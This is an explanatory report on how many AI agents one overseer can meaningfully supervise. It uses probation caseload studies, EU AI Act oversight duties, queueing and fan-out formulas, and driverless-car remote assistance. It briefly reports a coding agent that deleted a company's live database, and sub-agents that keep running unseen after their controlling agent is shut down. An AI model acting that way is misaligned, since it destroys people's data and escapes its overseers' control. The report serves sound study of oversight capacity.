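# How many AI agents one person can meaningfully oversee: the evidence on caseloads

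## Caseload, workload and what makes oversight meaningful

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and some run dozens at a time. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing when an agent goes wrong and acting on it. How many agents to assign each overseer is partly a staffing question, but there is a limit to how many one person can oversee, whatever the budget. Past that limit, the overseer still approves what the agents do but no longer catches their errors.

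Agents are often set up to pause before certain actions until a person approves them. One person can read every request from a single agent, but requests from thirty may arrive faster than anyone can read them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, calls the result oversight saturation. Reviewers come to over-trust the automated output and stop keeping their own understanding of the task, and repeated approval requests wear down their scrutiny until review becomes a reflex. This can go on for a long time before a failure slips through, so a clean record is weak evidence that the reviewer would have caught a fault.

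Oversight becomes strained well before one person has thirty agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that even one agent acts too fast and too often for the legally responsible person to control, and that the problem becomes acute when a few people answer for many agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

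### Two older versions of the problem

Probation services and child protection agencies have faced the same question about people for decades.

A probation officer supervises people serving a sentence in the community or released from prison. The officer works in a cycle of assessing the person, planning the supervision, delivering it and reviewing it, according to *Caseloads, workloads and staffing levels in probation services* (Ball, Buckley and Moore, 2021), a bulletin from the probation inspectorate for England and Wales. The aims are rehabilitation and public protection. The officer meets the person at appointments and learns about the rest of the week second-hand, if at all. Few people under supervision go on to do someone serious harm, and the service tries to predict who might. When a person breaks the terms of supervision, the officer can take the case back to court or, if the person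 had been released from prison, start the process of recalling them to custody.

A child protection worker investigates reports of abuse or neglect, and may keep working with a family if the danger remains. Some of the children stay at home and others are placed elsewhere. The worker visits, talks to the child, the parents and perhaps a teacher or doctor, and has to judge from this limited evidence what happens between visits. Most visits reveal no emergency. In the most serious cases, the worker can ask a court to remove the child.

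The overseer of AI agents is in a similar position. Logs show what an agent did, but Reid and colleagues point out that when several agents hand work to one another, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. Serious damage is rare in any one run (one agent's work on one task, from instruction to result), but it happens. They mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database. The overseer usually has some power to pause, stop or reverse the work. A company can also copy, pause and replay an agent, which nobody can do to a probationer, but the two cases are similar enough to make the older vocabulary useful.

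### Caseload and workload

Caseload is the number of cases, or agents, that one overseer holds at a time. Workload is the average time the overseer takes to do what each assigned case requires and to complete all other duties. This definition of workload follows the Child Welfare Information Gateway, a US government information service, as quoted in *Workload and Caseload Management* (2018), a literature review from the Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness at Penn State University.

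Two child protection workers with 12 cases each can have different workloads, which a report of case counts would not show. Standards from the Council on Accreditation, summarised in the same review, allow a worker up to 12 active investigations at a time, or 15 to 18 families receiving ongoing services. A worker with 12 investigations therefore has a full load, while one with 12 ongoing families has between two-thirds and four-fifths of a full load and could take at least three more.

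A low count can also mislead, because a worker with few cases may have the hardest ones and a heavy share of the paperwork. According to the Clearinghouse, how many cases a worker can carry depends on the type of task, its complexity, the client's needs and the worker's skill. According to the commentary on European probation rules, agencies should likewise assess the demands of individual cases as well as their number. Ball and colleagues conclude that nobody can set a precise target for probation caseloads, because case complexity, administrative help and available services all vary and affect one another.

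European probation statistics show that caseload alone is a poor measure of workload. The number of probationers per staff member ranged from 4.7 in Norway to 240 in Greece, with a median of 33. Greek staff are unlikely to have done fifty times as much work as Norwegian staff, so "supervising" someone probably meant something very different in the two countries. Similarly, two companies could each report ten agents per person but have very different oversight workloads if one company's agents summarise internal documents and the other's issue refunds.

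### What counts as one case

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) proposed the "human-agent ratio" as a new metric for companies that mix people and AI agents in teams. The ratio depends on how many agents a role or task needs and how many people it takes to guide them. According to the report, too few agents per person leaves capacity idle, while too many overwhelm people's ability to judge and decide, increasing business risk and burnout. Microsoft described the right ratio as critical and specific to the task, but gave no value for any task. Its advice under the heading "Set your human-agent ratio" covers which processes to automate and how to train staff.

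A caseload figure means little unless it specifies what counts as a case. In probation, a case is one person, but one AI agent can become several because it can start other agents to do parts of its task. Suppose an overseer deploys two agents in the morning. Each works through ten tasks during the day, one after another, and starts one helper agent for every task. Each run, whether by a main agent or a helper, takes 50 actions. One action in a hundred is escalated, meaning that it goes to the overseer for a decision.

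| Unit | Count for the day | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deployed | 2 | The helpers, and how busy each agent is |
| Agent running at the same moment | Up to 4 | How much work passes through over the day |
| Run | 40 | How long or difficult each run is |
| Action | 2,000 | Which actions could do harm |
| Escalated decision | 20 | Every fault that never reached the overseer |

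The same person on the same day may oversee two things or two thousand, depending on what is counted. A rule of "no more than five agents per person" could be met while the load grew tenfold, because each of the five could start sub-agents. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running, unseen, after someone has shut down the agent in charge. A count of deployed agents would miss these.

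Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) reports that the number of active agents in Microsoft 365 grew 15-fold in a year, and 18-fold in large enterprises. An agent counts as active if someone used it on at least one day in a 28-day period, or if it completed at least one run on its own. An agent that ran once in four weeks therefore adds as much to the total as one that ran all day, every day. The total is a reasonable measure of adoption, but it is almost no help in estimating how many overseers those companies need.

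The run is probably the closest match to a probation or child protection case, since it has a beginning, an end and a result that someone can judge. The number of escalated decisions tracks the overseer's hours better, because those decisions are what the overseer reads. But a company can easily manipulate that number, halving the apparent load by escalating half as much. Reid and colleagues suggest a limit on review load per reviewer, per level of risk and per period of time, which brings the count somewhat closer to a measure of workload. Anyone reporting a ratio has to specify the unit and whether helpers are counted.

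### A test for meaningful oversight

A ratio also needs a standard for when oversight is working. The phrase "human in the loop" does not provide one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that it can mean someone who approves a plan, confirms a transaction, watches a stream of activity or investigates an incident afterwards. Closer involvement does not guarantee better protection either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who really monitors a system from outside, and can step in, may oversee it better than someone who gives perfunctory approval to every decision.

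Article 14 of the EU's AI Act offers firmer ground. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The article then lists what the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

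- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

Under a companion provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers (the organisations that use the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

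Together these duties yield a working test. Oversight of AI agents is meaningful to the extent that the overseer

1. has the information needed to see what the agents are doing,
2. has the time to look at it,
3. can tell good work from bad, and
4. can stop the work or change the outcome.

The first part comes from the duty to enable monitoring, which requires more than an agent's own account of its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a real solution only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. The third part draws on the provisions about interpretation, automation bias and competence. An overseer who could not spot an error in a contract or code written by a colleague will not spot it when an agent makes it.

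The fourth part requires the power to override and stop agents, which depends heavily on timing. If an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the overseer has been notified but has no control over the outcome, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* puts it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts for similar reasons that emergency switches and rollbacks will always work on agents.

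Time is the only part of the test that Article 14 doesn't mention. It is inferred from the duty to "duly monitor" a system, which nobody can do without time to look at it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) supports this inference by listing time pressure among the things that undermine oversight. A person with a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough to respond well, and in extreme cases loses the chance to respond at all. Time is also the first part of the test to suffer as a caseload grows. Adding an eleventh agent doesn't change the logs, the training or the stop button, but it leaves fewer minutes for the other ten agents.

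Sterz and colleagues, who treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, say the overseer needs causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Knowledge and causal power correspond closely to the four-part test above. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Their example is monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, and they find little direct equivalent for it in the Act. The four-part test also omits it, which is a weakness wherever a company judges overseers by how much work their agents finish, because every halt then counts against the person who orders it.

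Article 14 does not limit how many systems one person may oversee. Its only staffing number applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A company could assign one person to five hundred high-risk agents without breaching a numerical limit, and a regulator who objected would have to show that the oversight was ineffective.

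These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, gives the new dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these systems, and gives the original date as 2 August 2026. For AI inside products that fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. Many of the agents that companies now run by the dozen, such as those that fix software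 or draft sales emails, will usually fall outside the high-risk categories, where the four-part test is voluntary.

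## How many cases one person's hours can cover

Time is the only requirement for meaningful oversight that a manager can calculate in advance. The manager takes the hours an overseer has, subtracts those not spent on cases, and divides the rest by the number of cases. Probation services have done this for years, and their method and mistakes are equally useful to anyone deciding how many AI agents to give one person.

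### From a working week to minutes per case

The probation service in England and Wales uses an online system, the Workload Measurement Tool, to compare the time an officer's cases should take with the time the officer has. According to Ball and colleagues, its standard allowances are 20% of an officer's time for holidays, sickness and training, and 16% for travel, computer problems, staff supervision and breaks. In a 37.5-hour week, the first allowance leaves 30 hours, and taking 16% off those leaves 25.2. Taking both percentages off the full week instead leaves 24 hours, which barely changes the results.

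| Cases per officer | Minutes per case each week | Minutes per case each month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 131 |
| 106 | 14 | 62 |
| 400 | 4 | 16 |

Inspectors found that the quality of probation work fell when caseloads exceeded 50. American probation departments have run caseloads of both of the larger sizes, and some English staff told inspectors that they had more than 100 cases.

The minutes in the table have to cover the appointment, the notes, the calls to police or housing services, and any thinking the officer does about the case. They also have to cover longer tasks. Staff said that an initial risk assessment and sentence plan took them 7.2 hours on average, according to *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office.

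If every case begins with one of these assessments and lasts 50 weeks, the assessment takes almost 9 minutes a week when spread over the life of the case. An officer with 50 cases then has about 22 minutes a week left for each, and an officer with 106 has less than 6. Roughly doubling the caseload therefore cuts the time left for supervising each person by nearly three-quarters. An officer with 400 cases would need 58 hours a week for the initial assessments alone.

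An overseer also has to spend time on each AI agent before judging any of its actions. They need to understand the task and enough of the background to recognise a mistake, and this takes about as long whether the agent goes on to take fifty actions or five hundred.

### Weighting the cases

Dividing hours by cases treats every case as taking the average time. A weighted caseload instead assigns an expected number of minutes to each type of case, adds up the minutes for all of an officer's cases and divides the total by the minutes the officer has available. The Workload Measurement Tool expresses the result as a percentage, where 100% means that the officer has no time to spare.

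In a hypothetical example, two officers each have 50 cases and 25.2 usable hours a week. A high-risk case needs 60 minutes a week and any other case needs 20. The first officer has 10 high-risk cases and 40 others, which take 1,400 minutes, or 93% of the officer's usable time. The second has 20 high-risk cases and 30 others, which take 1,800 minutes, or 119%.

Some evidence suggests that the mix of cases matters in practice. *Effective Workload Management in Child Welfare* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,244 survey responses from caseworkers at one American state's child welfare agency. The caseworkers reported whether their workload was manageable and whether they had worked overtime in the past month. Those with more than 12 investigations, the state's limit, were significantly more likely to report an unmanageable workload and overtime. So were those who handled at least two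 types of case at once, such as investigations and ongoing services. These are self-reports from a single survey, so they show an association but do not prove causation.

The second finding shows a weakness in simple weighting. The same state allows 12 investigations or 17 ongoing cases, so by simple weighting a worker with 6 investigations and 8 ongoing cases has 97% of a full load (50% plus 47%). That total leaves out the effort of switching between two kinds of work with different deadlines and procedures. Similarly, overseeing five agents on five unrelated software projects may well take more effort than overseeing five agents on one project.

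### How workload models fail

Even a well-weighted model may not show whether someone has too much work. A senior probation official told Ball and colleagues that the Workload Measurement Tool compares officers with one another and cannot show that any of them has too many cases. Officers took a score above 100% to mean that they had too much work, which the official said was a misreading. If one officer scores 130% and another 70%, the manager learns that the work is unevenly spread, but the official thought that the first officer might still be coping.

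The service did have a threshold for excessive workload, a score above 110% for four weeks in a row, and another senior official conceded that anything over 120% was, on average, too high. But many staff said their scores never dropped below 100%, and some had stopped looking because the number upset them. Managers could do little about high scores when every colleague who might take a case was also full, and balanced scores in such a team would mean only that everyone was equally overloaded.

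A more serious problem came to light when the agency in charge, HM Prison and Probation Service, checked how long the work really took. From 2022 it reviewed the timings behind its staffing estimates, mostly by surveying frontline staff. The largest review, finished in July 2024, covered sentence management, which is the supervision of a person from the start of a sentence to the end. The National Audit Office published the results, in full-time equivalent staff:

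| Sentence management staff | Number |
|---|---|
| Original staffing target | 10,298 |
| Needed, using the agency's adjusted timings | 15,658 |
| Needed, using the timings staff reported | 17,170 |
| In post, April 2024 | about 8,300 |

Based on its own adjusted timings, the agency had underestimated the staff the service needed by about 5,400 people. That is 34% of the staff needed and 52% of the original target. The service also had fewer people than planned, so it had been running with about half the staff required to do the work as intended. The agency described these estimates as indicative and commissioned an external review of them.

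The two estimates of need differ by about 1,500 people because one uses the times staff reported and the other uses the times the agency thought the work should take. Staff reported 7.2 hours for the initial assessment and plan, for example, but the agency counted six. In some cases the agency expected further training to make staff faster. It may, but until then an officer who is scheduled for six hours and needs 7.2 has to find the other 1.2 hours elsewhere.

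The errors also affected the tool that measured individual workloads. Between January 2022 and April 2024 it showed probation officers working at 118% of capacity on average. If the timings for their work were as far off as those for sentence management as a whole, the true figure was nearer 180%. But the agency's reviews found that it had been almost exactly right about unpaid work and had overestimated the staff needed for rehabilitation programmes. A company therefore can't fix a bad workload model by adding a standard margin to every estimate, and has to time the work instead.

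When officers score 180%, some of their work doesn't get done. Since 2022 the service has had an official procedure that lets overstretched local units drop some required activities, and in an average month of 2024–25, 46 of the 108 units were using it. The service knew which units were cutting back, but an overseer of AI agents who runs short of time can read each request less carefully and the log will still show the same number of approvals.

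### A capacity formula for AI agents

The same division works for agents, with the difference that their demands arrive by the hour. The number of agents one overseer has time for is

N = U / (a × e × r + m)

where

- N is the number of agents per overseer;
- U is the overseer's usable minutes in each hour;
- a is the number of actions each agent takes per hour;
- e is the share of those actions escalated to the overseer;
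- r is the number of minutes one review takes;
- m is the number of minutes per hour the overseer spends keeping track of each agent, apart from reviews.

The denominator is the time one agent takes up. Multiplying the agent's actions per hour by the share escalated gives reviews per hour, and multiplying that by the length of a review gives the minutes of review each hour. The tracking time covers things like remembering what the agent is for, checking its progress and noticing that it has gone quiet.

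U is easy to set too high. One check is the working hours of remote assistants, who help driverless vehicles through confusing situations. Companies that employ them described these jobs in early 2026 in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that assistants at Aurora, a driverless truck company, work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks away from their desks. According to May Mobility's more exact letter, most of its assistants work from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m. with 80 minutes of breaks, which leaves 50 minutes in each hour, the same as the probation tool's 16% allowance. An overseer who also has meetings, messages and a job of their own will have less, so 35 is a reasonable figure for illustration.

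Suppose U is 35, each agent takes 60 actions an hour, a review takes 2 minutes, and tracking takes 1 minute per agent. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

| Situation | Minutes each agent takes per hour | Agents per overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Every action escalated | 121 | 0.3 |
| 5% escalated | 7 | 5 |
| 1% escalated | 2.2 | 16 |
| Nothing escalated | 1 | 35 |
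| 5% escalated, agents twice as fast | 13 | 2.7 |
| 1% escalated, 3 minutes of tracking | 4.2 | 8 |

Reviewing everything a single agent does would take between three and four people. An overseer who never receives a request still can't keep track of more than 35 agents. Between these extremes, the share of cases escalated matters most, and choosing that share well is a separate problem.

The effects in the last two rows are easier to overlook. When agents become faster, each overseer can handle fewer of them unless a smaller share of actions needs review. A ratio of agents to overseers that was comfortable last year may therefore be too high after a model upgrade. Tracking time hardly matters when agents escalate often, but it becomes a major limit when they rarely do. With 1% escalated, going from one minute of tracking to three cuts the number of agents one person can oversee by about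 half. Counting only review time therefore greatly overestimates how many agents one person can oversee when those agents rarely escalate.

### Why queues form before the time runs out

The formula gives the number of agents that would take up all of the overseer's time. Running that many would be a mistake because requests arrive at uneven intervals. Several may come at once, followed by ten minutes with none, and the overseer cannot use the quiet time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet.

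Queueing theory puts a number on this. Utilisation, written u, is the share of the overseer's available time that reviews take up. In the simplest model with one reviewer, the average time a request waits before the review starts is

average wait = u / (1 − u) × r

When a reviewer is busy 50% of the time, a request waits for the length of one review. The wait rises to 2.3 reviews at 70%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. It rises so steeply at the high end because the reviewer has little free time to clear a backlog.

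In the example with 5% escalated, each agent generates 6 minutes of reviews an hour and needs 1 minute of tracking. With three agents, the overseer has 32 minutes left for reviews after tracking and needs 18 of them, so utilisation is 56% and the average wait is 2.6 minutes of working time. With four agents, utilisation is 77% and the wait is almost 7 minutes. With five, utilisation reaches 100%, the backlog keeps growing and the model gives no finite average wait. The practical limit is therefore three or four agents, even though the work from five would just fit into the hour.

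The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that short reviews are common and a few are very long, that one person handles the requests in order, and that each request stays in the queue until it is reviewed. If every review took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. Bursts of requests, such as when one broken service stops ten agents at once, would make the wait longer.

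Real agents also differ from the model in that an agent that pauses for approval sends no further requests while it waits, so the queue can't grow indefinitely. Instead, delays leave agents idle. This is safer than letting them continue unreviewed, but it pressures the overseer to rush, because idle agents are easier to notice than hasty reviews.

Requests wait less time when overseers share a queue. If two people, each busy 70% of the time, take requests from one queue, the average wait falls from 2.3 review lengths to just under 1, because each request goes to whoever is free first. Driverless-car companies work this way. Waymo's letter describes a pool of assistants who each take the next request from any car and then return to the pool. The drawback is that the person who answers hasn't been following that car. This matters little when the question is whether a lane is blocked, but more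 when it is whether an agent's tenth change to a program is consistent with the first nine.

Once a queue has formed, a company can add overseers, run fewer agents, escalate less or review faster. Only the first two keep the scrutiny of each action unchanged. For example, Zoox, which runs driverless taxis, says in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time, and will bring in more assistants, move work to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available to passengers. Taking agents out of service when the overseer is busy is the most direct way to protect review time, but few companies that run office agents are likely to have a rule for it.

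### Fan-out: the same question in robotics

Two decades ago, roboticists reached a similar formula for how many robots one person could operate, a number they called fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out the idea in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), and Jacob Crandall and colleagues developed it in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005).

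The calculation needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. A robot therefore goes through a cycle of interaction followed by neglect, and occupies the operator only for the first part. During the neglect time the operator can attend to other robots, one interaction time each. Counting the first robot as well gives

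fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

An agent that works for 20 minutes between requests and needs a 2-minute review has a fan-out of 11. The agents in the earlier example are roughly similar, since they escalate 5% of their 60 actions an hour, or three requests. The capacity formula gave a limit of only 5 of them, because it also deducted tracking time and the 25 minutes of each hour when the overseer is unavailable. Fan-out assumes an operator who is always at the desk and ready, and who never has two robots needing help at once.

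Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell examined that last assumption in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), using a simulation in which one person controlled several independent military drones. They added the time drones spent waiting for the operator. A drone might wait because the operator was busy with another one, needed a moment to understand the situation after switching, or had not noticed that the drone needed anything.

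Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the largest source of delay. Cummings and Mitchell also tested a highly automated system that acted by itself and left only exceptions to the operator. Predicted capacity still fell by 36%, even though queues should hardly matter in that arrangement. Applied to the fan-out of 11, a 36% cut would leave 7 agents and a 67% cut fewer than 4. These percentages come from one drone simulation and shouldn't be treated as constants for AI agents. But many companies now run agents in a similar way, and the result suggests that even when a person handles only exceptions, keeping track of everything else still takes attention.

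Neglect time is also much harder to measure for an AI agent than for a robot. A robot's performance has clearly fallen below an acceptable level when it stops or drives into a wall, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may produce plausible work for hours. If a company measures neglect time as the gap between the agent's requests for help, an agent that doesn't detect its own mistakes will appear to need almost no attention, and the company will overestimate its fan-out.

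### What the ratios for cars and drones measure

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or about 43 cars per assistant. The cars were providing over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week, or roughly 34 rides and 340 miles for every hour an assistant was on duty.

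The figure of 43 cars per assistant counts the whole fleet. Some of those cars will have been charging, parked or under repair at any moment, so the number of moving cars per assistant was lower. The 70 assistants also include a specialist team that deals with collisions, police and towing. In its letter to Markey, Waymo treated its actual operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential.

US rules for small drones set a much lower default ratio of one to one. Under section 107.35, one person may not be the remote pilot in command of more than one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. This ratio and Waymo's count different jobs. A remote pilot in command is responsible for the whole flight, whereas a Waymo assistant is responsible for answering a question, so the 43-fold gap doesn't mean that drones are 43 times harder to supervise than cars in city traffic.

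Waymo says its cars request help when their software detects an ambiguous situation, and that its assistants do not watch cars to decide when to step in. An assistant replies within seconds, and the software may accept or reject the advice. The car often resolves the matter before anyone answers. Tesla's letter likewise describes operators who monitor a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them to it, although in rare cases they can drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. In this report's terms, these people handle escalations, so they are not alerted when a car makes a mistake without requesting help.

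An outsider can't tell from the number of cars per assistant whether the assistants are mostly idle or close to their limit without also knowing how often cars ask for help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, according to his office's report on their replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also found no federal standards for remote assistance. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen substantially as its system has improved, which would allow more cars per assistant without changing anyone's workload.

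Even complete data on requests and response times would not show whether the answers were right. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport safety investigator, describes a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

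The car had escalated the right question at the right moment, and a person had answered it, so a count of requests handled would make this case look like a success even though the answer was wrong. The companies had all assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cited this case as a reason for doubt. The NTSB does not report how busy the assistant was, so the case is not evidence that overload causes wrong answers. Waymo checks its assistants' answers for both correctness and speed, but a ratio of cars to assistants reflects neither.

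The capacity formula for AI agents also leaves out the faults that nobody catches. Suppose five agents together make 100 faults in a month, and 60 of these reach the overseer, who recognises 80% of them. The detection rate, meaning the share of real faults caught, is 48%. The company then cuts the share of actions escalated from 5% to 1%, and only 30 of every 100 faults now reach the overseer. If the overseer still recognises 80% of those, the detection rate falls to 24%. By the capacity formula, the same person can now oversee 16 agents instead of 5. If the company adds the extra agents and each agent makes faults at the old rate, the number of uncaught faults rises from 52 a month to about 243.

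## What smaller caseloads changed in probation

Dividing an officer's hours by the number of cases shows how much time each case gets, but not what that time achieves. Researchers have tested whether more time per case makes a difference in probation by giving some officers far fewer people to supervise and comparing the results. The main outcome in these studies is recidivism, meaning new offending during or after supervision, usually measured by arrests or convictions.

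### The 14-site trials

During the 1980s every US state adopted some form of intensive supervision. An officer or small team typically supervised 25 people, met them often, tested them for drugs without warning and strictly enforced the rules of their sentences. Supporters expected closely watched people to commit fewer crimes, which would save money on prisons. A programme in Georgia reported low recidivism and other places copied it, but the early evaluations had no properly matched comparison groups.

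The US Justice Department paid for a better test, which ran from 1986 to 1991. *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) gives the results for 14 programmes in nine states and about 2,000 people. Each site chose a pool of eligible adults, excluding anyone whose current conviction was for a violent crime. RAND Corporation researchers then randomly assigned these people to intensive supervision or a comparison group. At eight sites, the comparison group had routine probation or parole (supervision after release from prison).

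People in the intensive supervision programmes met their officers 5.8 times a month on average, compared with 1.6 times under routine supervision. Petersilia assumes about 20 minutes per meeting, so they had nearly two hours of contact a month instead of about half an hour.

Arrests did not fall. Within a year, police had arrested 37% of the people under intensive supervision and 33% of those under routine supervision. People under intensive supervision were not arrested later, and their alleged offences were no less serious. Ventura County in California was an exception, with arrest rates of 32% under intensive supervision and 53% in the comparison group, but that group was also under a form of intensive supervision, with fewer meetings.

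Technical violations, which are breaches of supervision rules that are not themselves crimes, such as missing an appointment or a curfew, rose sharply under intensive supervision. Across the sites, 65% of people under intensive supervision had at least one, compared with 38% under routine supervision. Houston's gap, 81% compared with 33%, was wider than the overall gap.

The averages are not quite like for like, because they compare all 14 intensive programmes with routine supervision at only eight sites. Across those eight sites alone, the simple averages for intensive and routine supervision are 61% and 43% for technical violations, and 36% and 29% for arrests. The gap in violations is smaller, but there is still no sign that intensive supervision reduced arrests.

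In Houston, the extra violations sent more people back to prison, although many places had adopted intensive supervision to relieve prison crowding. There, 21% of people on intensive parole returned to prison for technical violations, compared with 4% of those on routine parole. Police arrested the two groups at similar rates, but by the end of the year about 30% of the intensive group were in prison, compared with 18% of the routine group. Across the 12 programmes that added supervision to ordinary probation or parole, the cost averaged $7,200 per person for the year, compared with about $4,700 for routine supervision.

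### Closer watching finds more breaches

People under intensive supervision face more rules and checks, which gives them more chances to break a rule and officers more chances to notice. More recorded violations therefore don't necessarily mean that the supervision made people behave worse.

Drug testing shows how large this effect can be. In Contra Costa County, California, people under intensive supervision took 1.7 drug tests a month and those under routine supervision took 0.2, roughly 20 and 2 a year. Suppose everyone uses drugs equally often and each test independently has a 10% chance of being positive. The chance of at least one positive result in a year is then 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) under intensive supervision and 19% (1 − 0.9²) under routine supervision. Officers would record more than four times as many drug users in the intensive group, with no difference in behaviour.

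The same problem affects arrests. Petersilia warns that official recidivism figures partly measure how well the justice system detects crime. If intensive supervision cut crime by 20% but raised the share of crimes that led to an arrest by 25%, the number of arrests would stay the same. Participants in Contra Costa told interviewers they were more likely than people on routine probation to get caught for violations, especially drug violations.

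The arrest figures therefore can't prove that intensive supervision had no effect on crime. But the two groups' conviction rates over the year did not differ either. A real reduction in crime could be missing from both measures only if better detection had almost exactly offset it at site after site.

Finding more technical violations, such as missed curfews, might still have been worthwhile if they were early signs of crime, but data from the California and Texas sites give little support to that idea. The researchers found few significant correlations between the number of violations and the number of arrests, and people who broke the rules were no more likely than others to be arrested for a new crime. The test isn't conclusive because some rule-breakers spent part of the year in custody, which would have weakened any link.

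A company that reduces the number of AI agents per overseer should expect the same problem. If its agents make 100 faults a month and the detection rate rises from 40% to 60%, recorded faults go up from 40 to 60 even though the agents behave as before. A manager who looks only at the fault count will think the change has backfired. Seeded faults, which are known faults placed among real work, let the company measure the detection rate directly because it knows how many there were to find. The company also has to check which additional faults its overseers are catching, because finding 20 more badly named files a month would not justify a second overseer's salary.

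Later studies of intensive supervision have mostly had similar results to the 14-site trials. Gill's (2010) meta-analysis, *The Effects of Sanction Intensity on Criminal Conduct*, found no evidence that people in intensive programmes did better than those under traditional supervision. Gill called for research into methods that put managing behaviour ahead of the number of contacts and caseload size. Jordan Hyatt and Geoffrey Barnes later ran a randomised trial with high-risk probationers in Philadelphia. Those under intensive supervision reoffended about as often as the comparison group, but they had more technical violations and more of them spent time in jail.

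### Smaller caseloads in three agencies

The 14 programmes spent their money largely on staff, who mostly did surveillance. Officers judged about half the people in the trials to be dependent on drugs, but often struggled to find them treatment. About a third of the new arrests were drug-related. In California and Texas, people who took part in more activities such as counselling and paid work had 10 to 20% lower recidivism. But the trials did not assign people to those activities at random, so those who took part in more of them may have been the people most willing to change.

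Jalbert, Rhodes and colleagues (2011), in *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Reduced Probation Caseload Size*, asked whether smaller caseloads would work better in agencies whose officers did more than monitor people. They looked for agencies that followed evidence-based practice, in which officers assess each person's risk of reoffending, concentrate on those at higher risk, and arrange treatment for problems that contribute to crime, such as addiction. They screened more than two dozen agencies, found few that did all this across the whole organisation, and settled on Oklahoma City, Polk County in Iowa, and four court districts in Colorado.

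The Oklahoma City study began as a randomised trial of officers. Of 27 volunteers, about half received caseloads of around 50 and the rest kept regular ones. Officers with reduced caseloads averaged 54 cases during the study, and the others averaged 106. The trial broke down because many of the volunteers with regular caseloads moved to administrative jobs or left.

The researchers switched to difference in differences, which measures how much outcomes changed for the officers who received smaller caseloads and subtracts the change for all other officers over the same period. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as volunteers being better officers from the start, but not the effect of something else that changed for only one group.

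The estimated risk of arrest for a serious crime was about 35% lower under officers with smaller caseloads (one-tailed p = .018). Under the model, police would arrest just under 25% of the people these officers supervised within two years, compared with roughly 35% under regular caseloads. The result was fairly stable with shorter follow-up periods, although it was no longer statistically significant at one year.

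People supervised by officers with smaller caseloads made 6.5 office visits a year, compared with 4.7 under regular caseloads. They were also more likely to have a record of treatment for drugs, alcohol or mental health (44% against 17%), and officers more often identified a history of alcohol or drug abuse (42% against 30%). The agency had assigned people to officers more or less at random, so the researchers suspected that officers with more time were noticing problems that the others missed. One officer said they could schedule hour-long visits, while another with a regular caseload reported "treading water". Recordings of a small number of meetings showed little improvement in officers' interviewing skills, so the benefit may have come more from spotting needs and arranging help than from better conversations.

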